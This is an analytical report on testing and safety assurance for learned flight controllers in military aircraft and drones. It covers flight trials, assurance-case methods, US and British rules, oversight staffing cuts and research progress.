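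According to Saab, the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and cut off command-and-control data to see whether the agent could cope. This is a sensible robustness test that covers one possible effect of jamming, the loss of information. Deception is harder to handle because false data can look normal, so an agent that responds well to a missing position report may still fly towards a false position. The Centaur flights therefore provide limited evidence of how the agent would perform against jamming, and almost none of how it would handle deception.

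The Gripen's software separates mission programs from the functions that keep the aircraft flying. A faulty agent can still choose a bad manoeuvre, but it should be less able to disturb the flight controls. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that Saab emphasises being able to test agents without an experimental aircraft and without staying on military ranges. Testing outside a range makes the geofence and the safety pilot more important, since mistakes may affect people who are not part of the test.

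Saab had also been flying its own agents for about two years when it revealed them in autumn 2026. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists that the agents were ready for operational use and that only the customer's ability to absorb them was holding them back. He suggested that absorbing them might take months or a few years. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* adds that the agents accumulated millions of simulated flight hours and that Saab built safety into their development from the start. It gives no number of flights, takeovers or broken limits, so the claim that the agents are ready is still the manufacturer's opinion.

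AIN reports that a new computing centre lets Saab simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time older computers took to run 1,200 simulations. But if the simulator has the wrong value for the aircraft's weight, every run will repeat the error.

### Aircraft with no pilot aboard

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which began flight tests that October. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

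*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) reports that the company's standard autopilot has flown about 9.3 million hours on slower drones. The YFQ-42A used a new autopilot designed for hard manoeuvres, which had made only about 43 flights when the company's president spoke after the crash. The older autopilot's record did not protect against a mistake in the new one. The new one was a non-linear inversion autopilot, a conventional type that uses a model of the aircraft to calculate which control movements should produce the desired motion. If the model underestimates the aircraft's weight, for example, the autopilot will command too little lift.

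Neither account describes this autopilot as a learned controller, so the crash is not evidence against reinforcement learning. It still matters for learned policies because they usually send their commands through a conventional autopilot, as the one on the drone in the wood did. A safety filter that takes its weight figure from the same source as the autopilot would have the same error and might approve the command that causes the crash, so it needs an independent check on the weight.

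The aircraft also had no pilot aboard to notice that something was wrong. A safety pilot might not have saved it so soon after take-off, but the crash illustrates how much the X-62A's record depends on supervision. A test with a human always ready to intervene can't show what would have happened without one. Engineers can only estimate that by replaying each takeover in a simulator, as they do with a filter's interventions.

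General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed by 21 May after a joint review with the Air Force. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* reports that Timothy Helfrich, the colonel overseeing the programme, said the response justified accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. This is a reasonable argument for an uncrewed aircraft over an empty desert, where a fault found early may destroy an airframe but saves lives later. The argument is weaker when tests bring people close to the aircraft.

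*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A in flight in October. A person in another cockpit is a much weaker protection than a safety pilot aboard. The F-22's pilot must also fly the fighter, may not see the drone, and can correct it only while the link between them works. Jamming that link would remove the supervisor when the drone's own information is also likely to be worst. The drone therefore needs a safe response that it can carry out alone, and testers should check that response by deliberately cutting the link.

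The trials have also grown. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the Air Force planned to test CCAs alongside crewed aircraft in a large exercise called Emerald Flag. In November, CCAs flew in formation under Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy product (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By December, four CCAs were taking part in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

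### How many of these agents used reinforcement learning

Announcements of these flights nearly always use the term "AI", which does not identify how the developers built the agent. The name of the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme does not establish that it uses reinforcement learning, since "reinforcements" can mean extra forces. The table separates what the developers or officials have stated from what a reader might assume.

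| Agent or controller | Stated training method | Who could take over |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight agents, 2020 | Reinforcement learning | Nobody, since the aircraft were simulated |
| X-62A in ACE, 2022–23 | Machine learning, with no method named | Safety pilot aboard |
| X-62A in HAVE HEAT, 2026 | None named | Safety pilot aboard |
| F-16 in VENOM, 2026 | None named | Pilot aboard, with a switch |
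| Centaur on the Gripen E, 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Safety pilot aboard |
| Saab's own agents, revealed 2026 | "Various AI techniques" | Not stated |
| YFQ-42A autopilot, 2026 | Conventional model-based control | Nobody aboard |

Centaur is the clearest case of reinforcement learning on a full-size fighter. Osborne's *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen* independently describes its training as reinforcement learning. Saab's own agents probably use the method at least in part. AIN reports that the company's training academy produces reinforcement learning agents, develops large language models, and can combine the two in hybrid agents. The ACE agents may well have used reinforcement learning too, given the programme's origins in AlphaDogfight, but the official accounts neither confirm nor rule this out.

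Most of these flights are evidence that the test methods work, whatever software was flying. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, especially when the agent is a hybrid, because a dangerous manoeuvre could come from the part that chose the task or the part that flew it. A buyer should therefore ask the developer which parts of the agent learned from reward and which version flew each test. The flight logs should record every attempt, including failures, along with each takeover by the pilot, each correction by the filter and the smallest margin to every limit.

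## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The person who decides whether to approve an aircraft for service receives simulator results, proofs about the filter, failure searches and flight logs, but usually ran none of the tests. Approval can still be a mistake when all of this evidence is sound, because the tests may have covered an older version, a different place or less demanding use.

### The assurance case

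An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top-level claim might be "this drone can patrol this valley by day, in winds up to 10 metres per second, without endangering anyone". The developer divides this claim into narrower ones until a test, proof or analysis can support each, and records the assumptions behind every step.

Suppose the claim that the drone stays in its area rests on a proof about its filter. The proof assumes that the position error never exceeds 5 metres, and the only support for that figure is a week of receiver tests in open country. If the drone will fly between tall buildings, which reflect satellite signals, this branch of the argument fails, however good the proof is. A reader could easily miss this gap if the proof and the test results were in separate reports.

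A hazard analysis such as Senczyszyn and colleagues' RL-STPA supplies many of the claims, but someone still has to choose the criteria for passing. The claims also depend on the aircraft and the flight. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) presents one safety case with adjustable parts. Software uses it to generate a version for each request to fly a small drone into controlled airspace. A drone with a heavy camera then needs its own argument instead of one written for a lighter drone.

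### AMLAS-RL on a delivery vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a six-stage procedure for building such an argument about a learned policy. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for other kinds of machine learning. The paper's example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods past one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, where its load may be damaged. The policy takes 48 range-sensor values as input and sets the speed of two wheels.

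Stage 1 sets the scope and the safety requirements. On at least 60 per cent of missions, the vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out at 250 steps. It must spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, a limit taken from a hazard analysis. It may hit the obstacle on at most 10 per cent of missions, because recovering a damaged vehicle puts staff at risk.

Stage 2 turns these requirements into requirements for the learned component. For an image classifier, that might mean setting a maximum rate of missed objects. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements apply to it unchanged. The team flags the limits on unsafe zones and collisions because both can conflict with reaching the goal quickly.

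Stage 3 deals with data. A policy has no fixed dataset, because the simulator produces new data during training. The team therefore asks whether the simulator moves the vehicle realistically, covers the operating conditions, imitates the real sensors and shows the policy important situations often enough. The developers then write a training plan and a test plan. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers are not allowed to see while they build the policy.

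In Stage 4, the developers train the policy with a reward for progress and penalties for collisions and time in unsafe zones, then run 1,000 trials. In Stage 5, the separate team runs 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle starts 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. The team also uses model checking, in which software calculates probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour.

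| Measure | Requirement | Developers' trials | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy missed two requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues send it back to Stage 3. In Stage 6, which the policy never reached, the team would test it inside the complete vehicle on whole deliveries and log the sequence of events before each fault. They would also look for odd behavior that the reward permits, such as always driving in reverse, which might endanger the load.

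The hidden plan was useful, since the developers' own trials had found nothing wrong. But the passes deserve more suspicion than they get in the paper. The second requirement limits every mission, while the figures are averages. A vehicle that spent 32 steps in unsafe zones on half its missions and none on the rest would average 16. The first requirement was only narrowly met. A policy with a true success rate of 59 per cent would score 60 per cent or better in about a quarter of such 1,000-trial tests.

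Model checking adds less than it seems to, because the team estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 further trials of the same policy. The result mostly repeats what random trials already show. The printed formulas also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first formula requires a collision on at least 60 per cent of missions. The printed reward subtracts a negative cost, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. The results suggest these are misprints, but an approver should still ask someone to restate every formal requirement in plain words.

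AMLAS-RL also assumes that the Stage 1 requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. A requirement that allows a collision on one mission in ten may be tolerable for a cart in a closed warehouse, but an aircraft could meet the same requirement, with all six stages followed perfectly, and still be too dangerous to fly.

### Seventeen questions for a small drone

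People who write an assurance case tend to look for evidence that supports it. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) try to counter this with SAFE-RL, which uses questions instead of claims. Its 17 questions are grouped under readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control, and the developer has to give evidence for each answer.

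Three specialists, two of them co-authors, applied the questions to their own projects. One question was whether the system can detect unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The developer of a drone that avoids obstacles proposed measuring how far each sensor reading lies from the training data. A second specialist, working on drone routes and battery use, admitted they had no complete answer and assumed the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. An approver learns a good deal from such an answer, which a conventional case might have left out.

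SAFE-RL suits an early design review. It sets no pass marks and has no separate verification team, so AMLAS-RL is the better basis for a final decision. SAFE-RL's questions could still help a reader find what is missing from an AMLAS-RL case.

### What the official rules require

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the surveillance drone judged below.

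Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The officials must confirm that the weapon's reliability has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They must also confirm that lawyers have reviewed it, that operators can switch its functions on and off, and that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

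A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. Smaller changes made after the first operational tests still need enough testing to show that critical safety features have not got worse. This is probably the directive's most useful rule for a learned policy, since it also covers retraining. However, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

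The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but gives no number. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives. The research and engineering office is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Until a programme has such a threshold, whether the evidence is enough depends on the judgement of its reviewers.

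The text may soon change, if it has not already. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and there was still no public report of a new version in early December. The memorandum also says that no company should be able to materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help an approver who needs to know which version is in use.

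The US testing guidebooks are advisory. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because small changes in input can change their output. It recommends involving testers from the start, writing testable requirements, and using mathematical proof alongside physical trials. It leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions, so the reviewer of a learned flight controller gets mostly general guidance.

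A companion guidebook for autonomous systems should address the subject more directly, with advice on run-time assurance and continuous testing. In May 2026, the *Autonomous Systems* web page of the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense) still listed the guidebook as under development and due in 2024.

British practice starts from the assurance case, which the Ministry of Defence calls a safety case. Its Defence Standard 00-56 on safety management applies to both armed and unarmed defence systems, so a British surveillance drone that carries no weapon still needs a safety argument. In the US, the directive does not cover such a drone, so other safety and airworthiness rules must cover it.

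### Fewer people to check the evidence

These rules depend on experienced reviewers, and the Pentagon has cut their number. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, examined the office that oversees operational testing, which had 173 weapon programmes on its list in 2025. After a reorganisation that began that May, the remaining staff took on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They told GAO that this raises the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Stopping a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

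Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the cuts removed nearly 100 civilian posts. Congress had asked the office to report on the effects within 60 days of a spending law, but the office had not done so by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff also told GAO that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some operational tests. The directive requires testing whichever route a programme takes, but this only helps if someone has time to enforce it.

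The team that promotes responsible AI is short of people too. It had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to a second GAO study described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan remained unfinished. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials said AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines.

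This makes a signature from the test office weaker evidence than it was in 2024, unless the approver can find out who read the file and how long they had. It does not show that a particular aircraft is unsafe.

### Which demands the evidence can meet

The directive's requirements are a reasonable checklist even for systems it does not cover. Evidence about a learned policy can be very useful for judging whether it meets some of these requirements, but hardly helps with others.

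| Demand | Relevant evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to limits of area and time | Proof about the filter, measured position errors, flight tests | Far, while the sensors work |
| Keep safety features intact after a change | Replayed failures, side-by-side simulation, a proof that does not depend on the policy | Fairly far, if every flight has a version number |
| Withstand adaptive opponents | Attackers trained against the final version | Shows weaknesses but gives no failure rate |
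| Use technology that staff can audit and explain | Training records, logs of commands and interventions | Shows what happened, but seldom why the network chose it |
| Allow appropriate human judgement over force | Trials with operators, training records, time available to decide | The policy's own results hardly bear on it |
| Comply with the law of war | Legal review of the weapon and its intended use | Reward and cost cannot establish it |

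More simulation does not improve the last two rows. Even if a policy flies ten million simulated hours without breaking a limit, an operator might still have only three seconds to judge whether the people on a screen are soldiers.

### A worked judgement

Suppose an army base wants to patrol its boundary with an unarmed drone. A learned policy steers the drone, a filter enforces a geofence and a minimum distance from other aircraft, and a conventional autopilot turns the commands into motor speeds. Other small drones share the base's airspace, and a public road runs along one side of the base. The approver has decided that the drone may come too close to another aircraft at most once in 10,000 flight hours. The figures in this example are invented.

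| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence often offered instead | Sign that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its separation | Proof about the filter, detection distances measured in flight, a failure search with realistic sensor errors | Millions of simulated flights with exact positions for every aircraft | In some permitted condition, the camera detects other aircraft too late |
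| It stays in its area | Proof about the filter, with measured position errors and wind, and tests with false positions | A map of past flights that all stayed inside | The policy and the filter share one receiver, and nothing checks it |
| It fails safely | Tests that remove the link, navigation and sensors, one at a time and together | A demonstration of flying home after losing the link | The fallback needs something that the same fault can remove |
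| It behaves the same after an update | A new failure search, replays of old failures, intervention rates for each version | A higher reward or success rate | The filter intervenes much more often, or nobody knows which version flew |

The developer submits a million simulated flights and 60 real flights totalling 40 hours, all without a breach. The real flights alone can't support the separation claim, since ruling out a rate above one breach in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without a breach. The claim therefore depends on the filter and its sensors. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the drone needs 34 metres to detect another drone and turn away safely. Its camera detects small drones at 60 metres in good light but at only 25 metres against a low sun. The simulated flights could not reveal this because the simulator supplied exact positions. The claim fails for early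 morning and late evening, when the sun is low.

The geofence proof allows for a position error of 5 metres, and the logs are consistent with that. But both the policy and the filter rely on satellite navigation, and nobody has tested either with a false signal. A second source of position, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, could allow the drone to detect a disagreement and land. Without one, the claim holds only where interference is unlikely, which is a poor assumption at the boundary of a military base.

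The developer has cut the radio link 12 times, and each time the drone used satellite navigation to fly home. A jammer could block both the radio link and satellite navigation, and the drone would then be unable to fly home. Landing immediately would avoid this problem because it requires only a height reading and working motors, but it is acceptable over a fenced field and not over the road.

The developer also retrained the policy after the 45th flight. The filter intervened twice an hour in the 30 hours before the change (60 times) and nine times an hour in the 10 hours after it (90 times). There was still no breach, and the new version patrols slightly faster. The developer presents it as an improvement, but it depends on the filter far more than the old version did, and the filter would not protect against an undetected aircraft.

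The approver should refuse the requested use. It may be reasonable to approve a narrower one, in which the older version flies in the middle of the day over closed ground well away from the road, with no other aircraft and with an immediate landing as the fallback. These flights would have some value to the base and produce data about the real sensors. The approval should name the software version and lapse if anyone changes the policy, filter, camera, payload or area.

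Refusing to approve the drone can also put people at risk, because soldiers may then have to patrol the boundary on foot, perhaps under fire. An approver can properly accept a higher risk of losing the drone for that reason, since the loss would be mostly financial. The risk to people on the road needs a separate limit because they have not agreed to it.

### What stricter approval would achieve

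People who want safer military AI disagree about where to begin. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 for shared simulators, early contact between developers and testers, and test-safety rules suited to uncrewed systems. All three proposals make good practical sense. Small firms struggle to build and check a simulator alone, testers who become involved late discover requirements that no test can measure, and rules written to protect pilots may needlessly restrict an uncrewed aircraft over a desert. The White House memorandum similarly calls for plans for an AI test range.

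The best reply is that the tests may not be independent. An error in a shared simulator would distort the results of every programme that used it, and testers who helped to design a system may be reluctant to fail it. AMLAS-RL partly addresses this by hiding the final test plan from developers. A second simulator, built by other people and used only for final tests, would do more to address it.

In 2026, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, used a comparison with self-driving cars to argue for strict testing rather than a ban. The comparison is apt in one way, since learned systems on roads and in the air both meet rare situations their developers did not foresee. But testers have no record of opponents' behaviour comparable to the data on ordinary traffic, so strict tests can establish much less about combat. Supporters of her view can answer that approval should cover only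 the conditions tested, which is sound advice as long as commanders keep to those limits under pressure.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that military AI has not met basic safety engineering standards. The unfinished tasks and unfilled posts in GAO's reports partly support this criticism. Auto GCAS and the filter tests on the X-62A are evidence against applying it to all military AI, because engineers there defined the hazard, built a separate safeguard and tested it in flight. The criticism is best assessed one programme at a time, and the developer should have to rebut it with evidence.

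Others want technically informed regulation or a prohibition. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some organisations seek regulation or a ban on lethal autonomous weapons for ethical reasons. If the decision to kill requires human judgement, making the weapon more reliable does not answer the objection, so good test results need not persuade supporters of a ban. Their opponents can reply that a ban needs a definition, and Just Security points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. A permitted weapon may also differ from a forbidden one by a single software setting that no inspector can see.

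Regulation short of a ban could require a named version, a stated operating envelope and a published account of failures. Its weakness is that a regulator with too few engineers could not judge the assurance cases it collected. For the narrow controllers in this field, strict testing with enforced limits on use seems better supported than a ban. This does not settle whether a machine should ever choose a human target, because the argument for prohibiting that does not rest on failure rates.

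### Safe, lawful and wise

The patrol drone could keep its separation for years and still do harm. Someone might use it to follow a journalist, or to film homes beyond the fence with a long lens while the drone stayed inside. A geofence limits where the drone flies, but not where its camera points or who receives the pictures. The White House memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance with national-security AI and holds commanders responsible for obeying that rule.

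The drone's pictures might also help to choose a target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. Under the 2023 directive, the drone counts as an unarmed platform even if its images go straight to software that recommends strikes. An approver who knows of such a connection should ask for a legal review of the whole chain, even if the drone's own paperwork doesn't require one.

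A use can be lawful and technically safe but still unwise. A flight along a tense border, for example, may provoke the other side into shooting. A commander who knows the political situation should decide whether to make the flight, and the assurance case does not address that question. It is better to record separately the engineer's decision on safety, the lawyer's on legality and the commander's on whether the flight is worth making, so that nobody can present the engineer's signature as consent to all three.

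## Why progress is expected, and how far to plan on it

A military aircraft programme that starts now won't reach its final tests for years, so its planners have to judge which methods will exist by then. Better methods are likely because research is growing, civil firms need similar methods, simulators are getting faster, and AI models have begun to write machine-checked proofs. But these trends help with some parts of the problem much more than others, and planners who count on all of them could end up with an aircraft that nobody can approve.

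### More papers, and what they have achieved

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made an early attempt to track AI safety research. It grouped papers by their citations and looked for groups on robustness, interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and reward learning (teaching a model what people want). It did not treat safe reinforcement learning as a separate category, so the study is useful as history but is a poor measure of research in that field.

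Newer counts all show growth. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found increasing growth in AI safety papers since 2016, with a significant share on safe reinforcement learning. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted about 138 papers on reinforcement learning of every kind at five conferences in 2017 and about 1,202 in 2025, an average growth of 31 per cent a year. Some of the recent growth probably comes from work on language models, which does little for aircraft. Research on assurance is growing too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that the number published rose sharply from 2024.

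This growth matters to a planner only if violations decrease on the same tasks. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) trained seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 cases. It counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. The table omits a simple fixed-penalty method, which was safe in 12 cases.

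| Method | Year | Safe cases | Cases with the highest reward of any safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian | 2019 | 23 | 2 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2020 | 19 | 1 |
| FOCOPS, which limits each update | 2020 | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO, which alternates between reward and cost | 2021 | 14 | 3 |
| Sauté, which tracks the remaining budget | 2022 | 6 | 1 |
| P3O, which raises a penalty after violations | 2022 | 17 | 8 |

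The oldest method in the comparison was the safest, though it earned little reward. The comparison includes none of the newest methods, so it can't show whether they are better. It does show that a reported gain can carry over poorly to other tests. Sauté almost eliminated safety costs in its inventors' own tests, but in this comparison it met a much looser limit in only a quarter of cases. The tasks and code differ, so both results could be right.

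The rankings also depend on settings that have little to do with safety. In a task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues tightened the ordinary limit on how far each update can change the policy. This change alone raised the reward of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, above that of FOCOPS.

Recent papers give mixed results. *RECREG* (2026) tests a shielding method on two Safety Gym tasks. On the harder task, the method cut the violation rate from 18.8 per cent to 2.1, but the robot earned 62 per cent less reward than it did with no constraint. An earlier shielding method had a violation rate of 1.3 per cent and earned slightly less reward than the new one, but both differences are within the spread between runs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tests whether signals from a model that interprets images can improve Lagrangian training. On one task with a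 car-like robot, the catastrophe rate was 12.7 per cent with the signals and 13.2 without them, which the paper reports as no detectable improvement.

*SteinGate* (2026) is more encouraging. Its method kept the cost close to the limit, while Lagrangian methods stayed above it. But the plain Lagrangian method was the safest in Tomilin and colleagues' comparison, so the choice of tasks and settings may matter as much as the choice of method.

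The clearest gains come from adding a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained under a permissive enough filter can eventually perform as well as one trained directly under the hard constraint. In its Safety-Gymnasium experiments, even imperfect filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the policies performed at least as well as those from constrained methods. Building a good filter therefore looks like a better plan than waiting for a better training algorithm.

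### Civil demand and public money

Makers of self-driving cars, delivery drones and warehouse robots also need controllers that respect their limits in unfamiliar conditions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists applications from driving and drone flight to power electronics and reducing patients' medication. Military programmes can adopt much of this work.

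*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop for US National Science Foundation-funded researchers and others in the field, is less hopeful about industry. It argues that firms give safety a lower priority because it is hard to turn into revenue, so governments should fund the research. The argument is probably stronger for chatbots than for cars, since a car crash is visible and expensive for the manufacturer. The foundation has already run a programme on safe learning systems with the philanthropic partners Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and invited proposals in 2023 and 2024.

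A planner can reasonably expect civil firms to improve sensors, simulators and filters for ordinary weather, but armed forces will have to pay for most of the work on hostile conditions. A delivery firm can ground its drones in a storm and usually expect other aircraft to cooperate, so it has less reason than an armed force to test against a pilot who is trying to provoke a collision.

Defence spending on autonomy does not necessarily pay for assurance. The VENOM programme's converted F-16s will add flying hours, but the Pentagon has cut the staff who judge operational tests. The size of an autonomy budget is therefore weak evidence of progress in safety. A planner should check how much is set aside for test staff, range time and an independent simulator.

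### Faster simulators

Tomilin and colleagues' simulator, also called CRAX, runs entirely on a graphics processor. At its peak, it was 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one processor and would have taken close to a year with the older software.

Faster training makes results more reliable because researchers can do more runs. With two random seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval on a method's final score was about plus or minus 90 per cent of the average. With five seeds it fell to 22 per cent, and further seeds narrowed it only a little. Many published comparisons use three to five seeds, so some of the gains they report may be due to chance.

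The simulator reached about a million steps a second on the simpler tasks. An aircraft simulator would probably be much slower, because realistically modeling airflow or a camera facing a low sun takes far more computation per step.

Reinforcement learning methods are particularly weak when they rely on cameras. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced exact readings with small colour images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, even when it could ignore safety. On the other three, rewards fell and policies had more difficulty staying within the safety limit. Real drones have flown well using depth images, so the problem may be solvable, but success on tasks with exact readings is weak evidence that a policy will work from images.

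Shared tools also depend on researchers publishing their code. Schoellig and colleagues found that only 38 of 182 papers (21 per cent) from ten years of conference sessions on learning-based control came with open code. They call for benchmarks that measure robustness, safety, computing time and the prior knowledge each method needs, as well as task performance.

### AI that proposes and software that checks

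*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for using large general-purpose models, such as language models, in assurance. The model generates a test, a specification or a proof, and independent software checks it. If the check fails, the software returns the error to the model for another attempt. Only results that pass the check are used, so nobody has to trust the model.

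TARGET translates written traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the translation and builds simulated driving scenarios from it. SAFE reconstructs car crashes from accident reports, including their sketches of the road. A military version could turn airspace rules and mishap reports into simulated flights, which would give a search for failures better starting points.

Checking has limits, because a specification can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a model that formalises "return home if the radio link is lost" might leave out the deadline. Software can confirm that the rule is well formed, but someone who knows the mission has to notice the omission.

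The strongest evidence that AI can write useful proofs comes from ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash. The team restated each test as a claim about every possible input, Claude wrote a proof, and a small, trusted program checked it. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

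According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer that runs one task at a time. They establish that the tested parts of the libraries finish without crashing, but they don't rule out other bugs. A safety filter needs stronger proofs because it can run without crashing and still return the wrong command, or the right one too late.

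### Why the filter benefits before the policy

A filter's code is a good target for such proofs because it is short and its requirement is exact. Suppose the filter for the drone in the wood stores speed in centimetres per second and squares it in a 16-bit number, which can hold at most 65,535. At 10 metres per second the square is 1,000,000, which overflows to 16,960. With braking at 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10 metres to stop, but the code calculates 17 centimetres. Every test at 2.5 metres per second or less would pass. Trying to prove that the calculated distance is never too short at any permitted speed would expose the error.

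The claim "this policy will not hit a tree" has no equally exact statement. A proof would need a model of the wind, the camera, the branches and how each command changes the next image. Zheng and colleagues cite work that verified learned controllers together with a model of the vehicle, including an automatic emergency braking system. Such proofs are valuable, but they hold only as far as the model matches the vehicle. Even the corrected filter would fail if a heavy payload weakened the brakes.

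Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend proving properties of filters, monitors and the interfaces between components before trying to do the same for a whole foundation model. This also suits a long programme, because engineers who replace the policy may not have to verify the complete system again if the new policy meets the same interface requirements.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that now that proofs are easier to produce, the difficulty lies in choosing the right specification and model. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that sells this kind of expertise, but the overflow and payload examples support their point. AI can find the overflow error by working through the code, but someone has to weigh the drone to find the payload error.

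### What may not carry over to military use

Secrecy slows the exchange of results that helps civil research. For example, the public account of the HAVE HOLIDAYS flights leaves out how well the aircraft kept to its limits, so people on other programmes can't use it to learn from any failures. Classified programmes can share data with each other, but fewer people will then check it for mistakes.

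Better tools also help opponents. A faster simulator that helps a developer train a policy can also help an attacker search for the policy's weaknesses. The Go experiments suggest that attackers can often keep up with new defences using few resources. Progress in handling wind and sensor noise should last because neither adapts in response, but opponents do adapt, so progress against them may last only until they get a copy of the software.

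A safer controller may also encourage people to take more risks with it. If a new filter halves the collision rate per flight hour and a base then flies its drones three times as much, collisions rise by half. Commanders might also approve flights they would previously have refused, such as those over a road. This can still be sensible if the extra flights spare soldiers from dangerous patrols, but planners should forecast the total harm as well as the rate per hour.

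### How far to plan on it

There is no well-known survey of experts on when a learned flight controller will be able to meet a given failure rate. The closest forecast is about software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream. Less than a year later, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wrote that this had happened, but warned that verified systems can still have bugs. The forecast did well, but it doesn't cover when a policy will be able to fly safely in unfamiliar conditions.

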